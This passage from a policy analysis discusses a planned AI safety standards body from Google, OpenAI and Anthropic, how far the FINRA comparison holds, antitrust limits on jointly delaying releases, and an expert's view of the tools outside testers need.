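Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who suggested a US-led body, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to test advanced models.

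FINRA, a private organisation supervised by a federal agency, regulates American stockbrokers and can fine them or expel them from the industry. Brokers can't leave FINRA and keep trading with the public, whereas an AI company could quit a voluntary body and keep selling its models. The comparison therefore holds only if a law requires AI companies to be members or their customers insist on it.

A shared body could still help. If the three companies tested their models the same way before release, each would know more about whether the others were being careful. If the model in *Racing to Ruin* is right, that knowledge alone might make restraint easier. The companies could also agree in writing to hold back any model that failed, with a penalty for breaking the agreement. Competition law might make such an agreement difficult, because rivals that jointly delay their products can look like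 a cartel.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed tests, a duty to fix what the testers find, and clarity about who is responsible for what. A standards body could supply the first two on its own. It could enforce the duty to fix problems only if the companies gave it power over their releases, and most of them have been reluctant to give their own safety staff that power.
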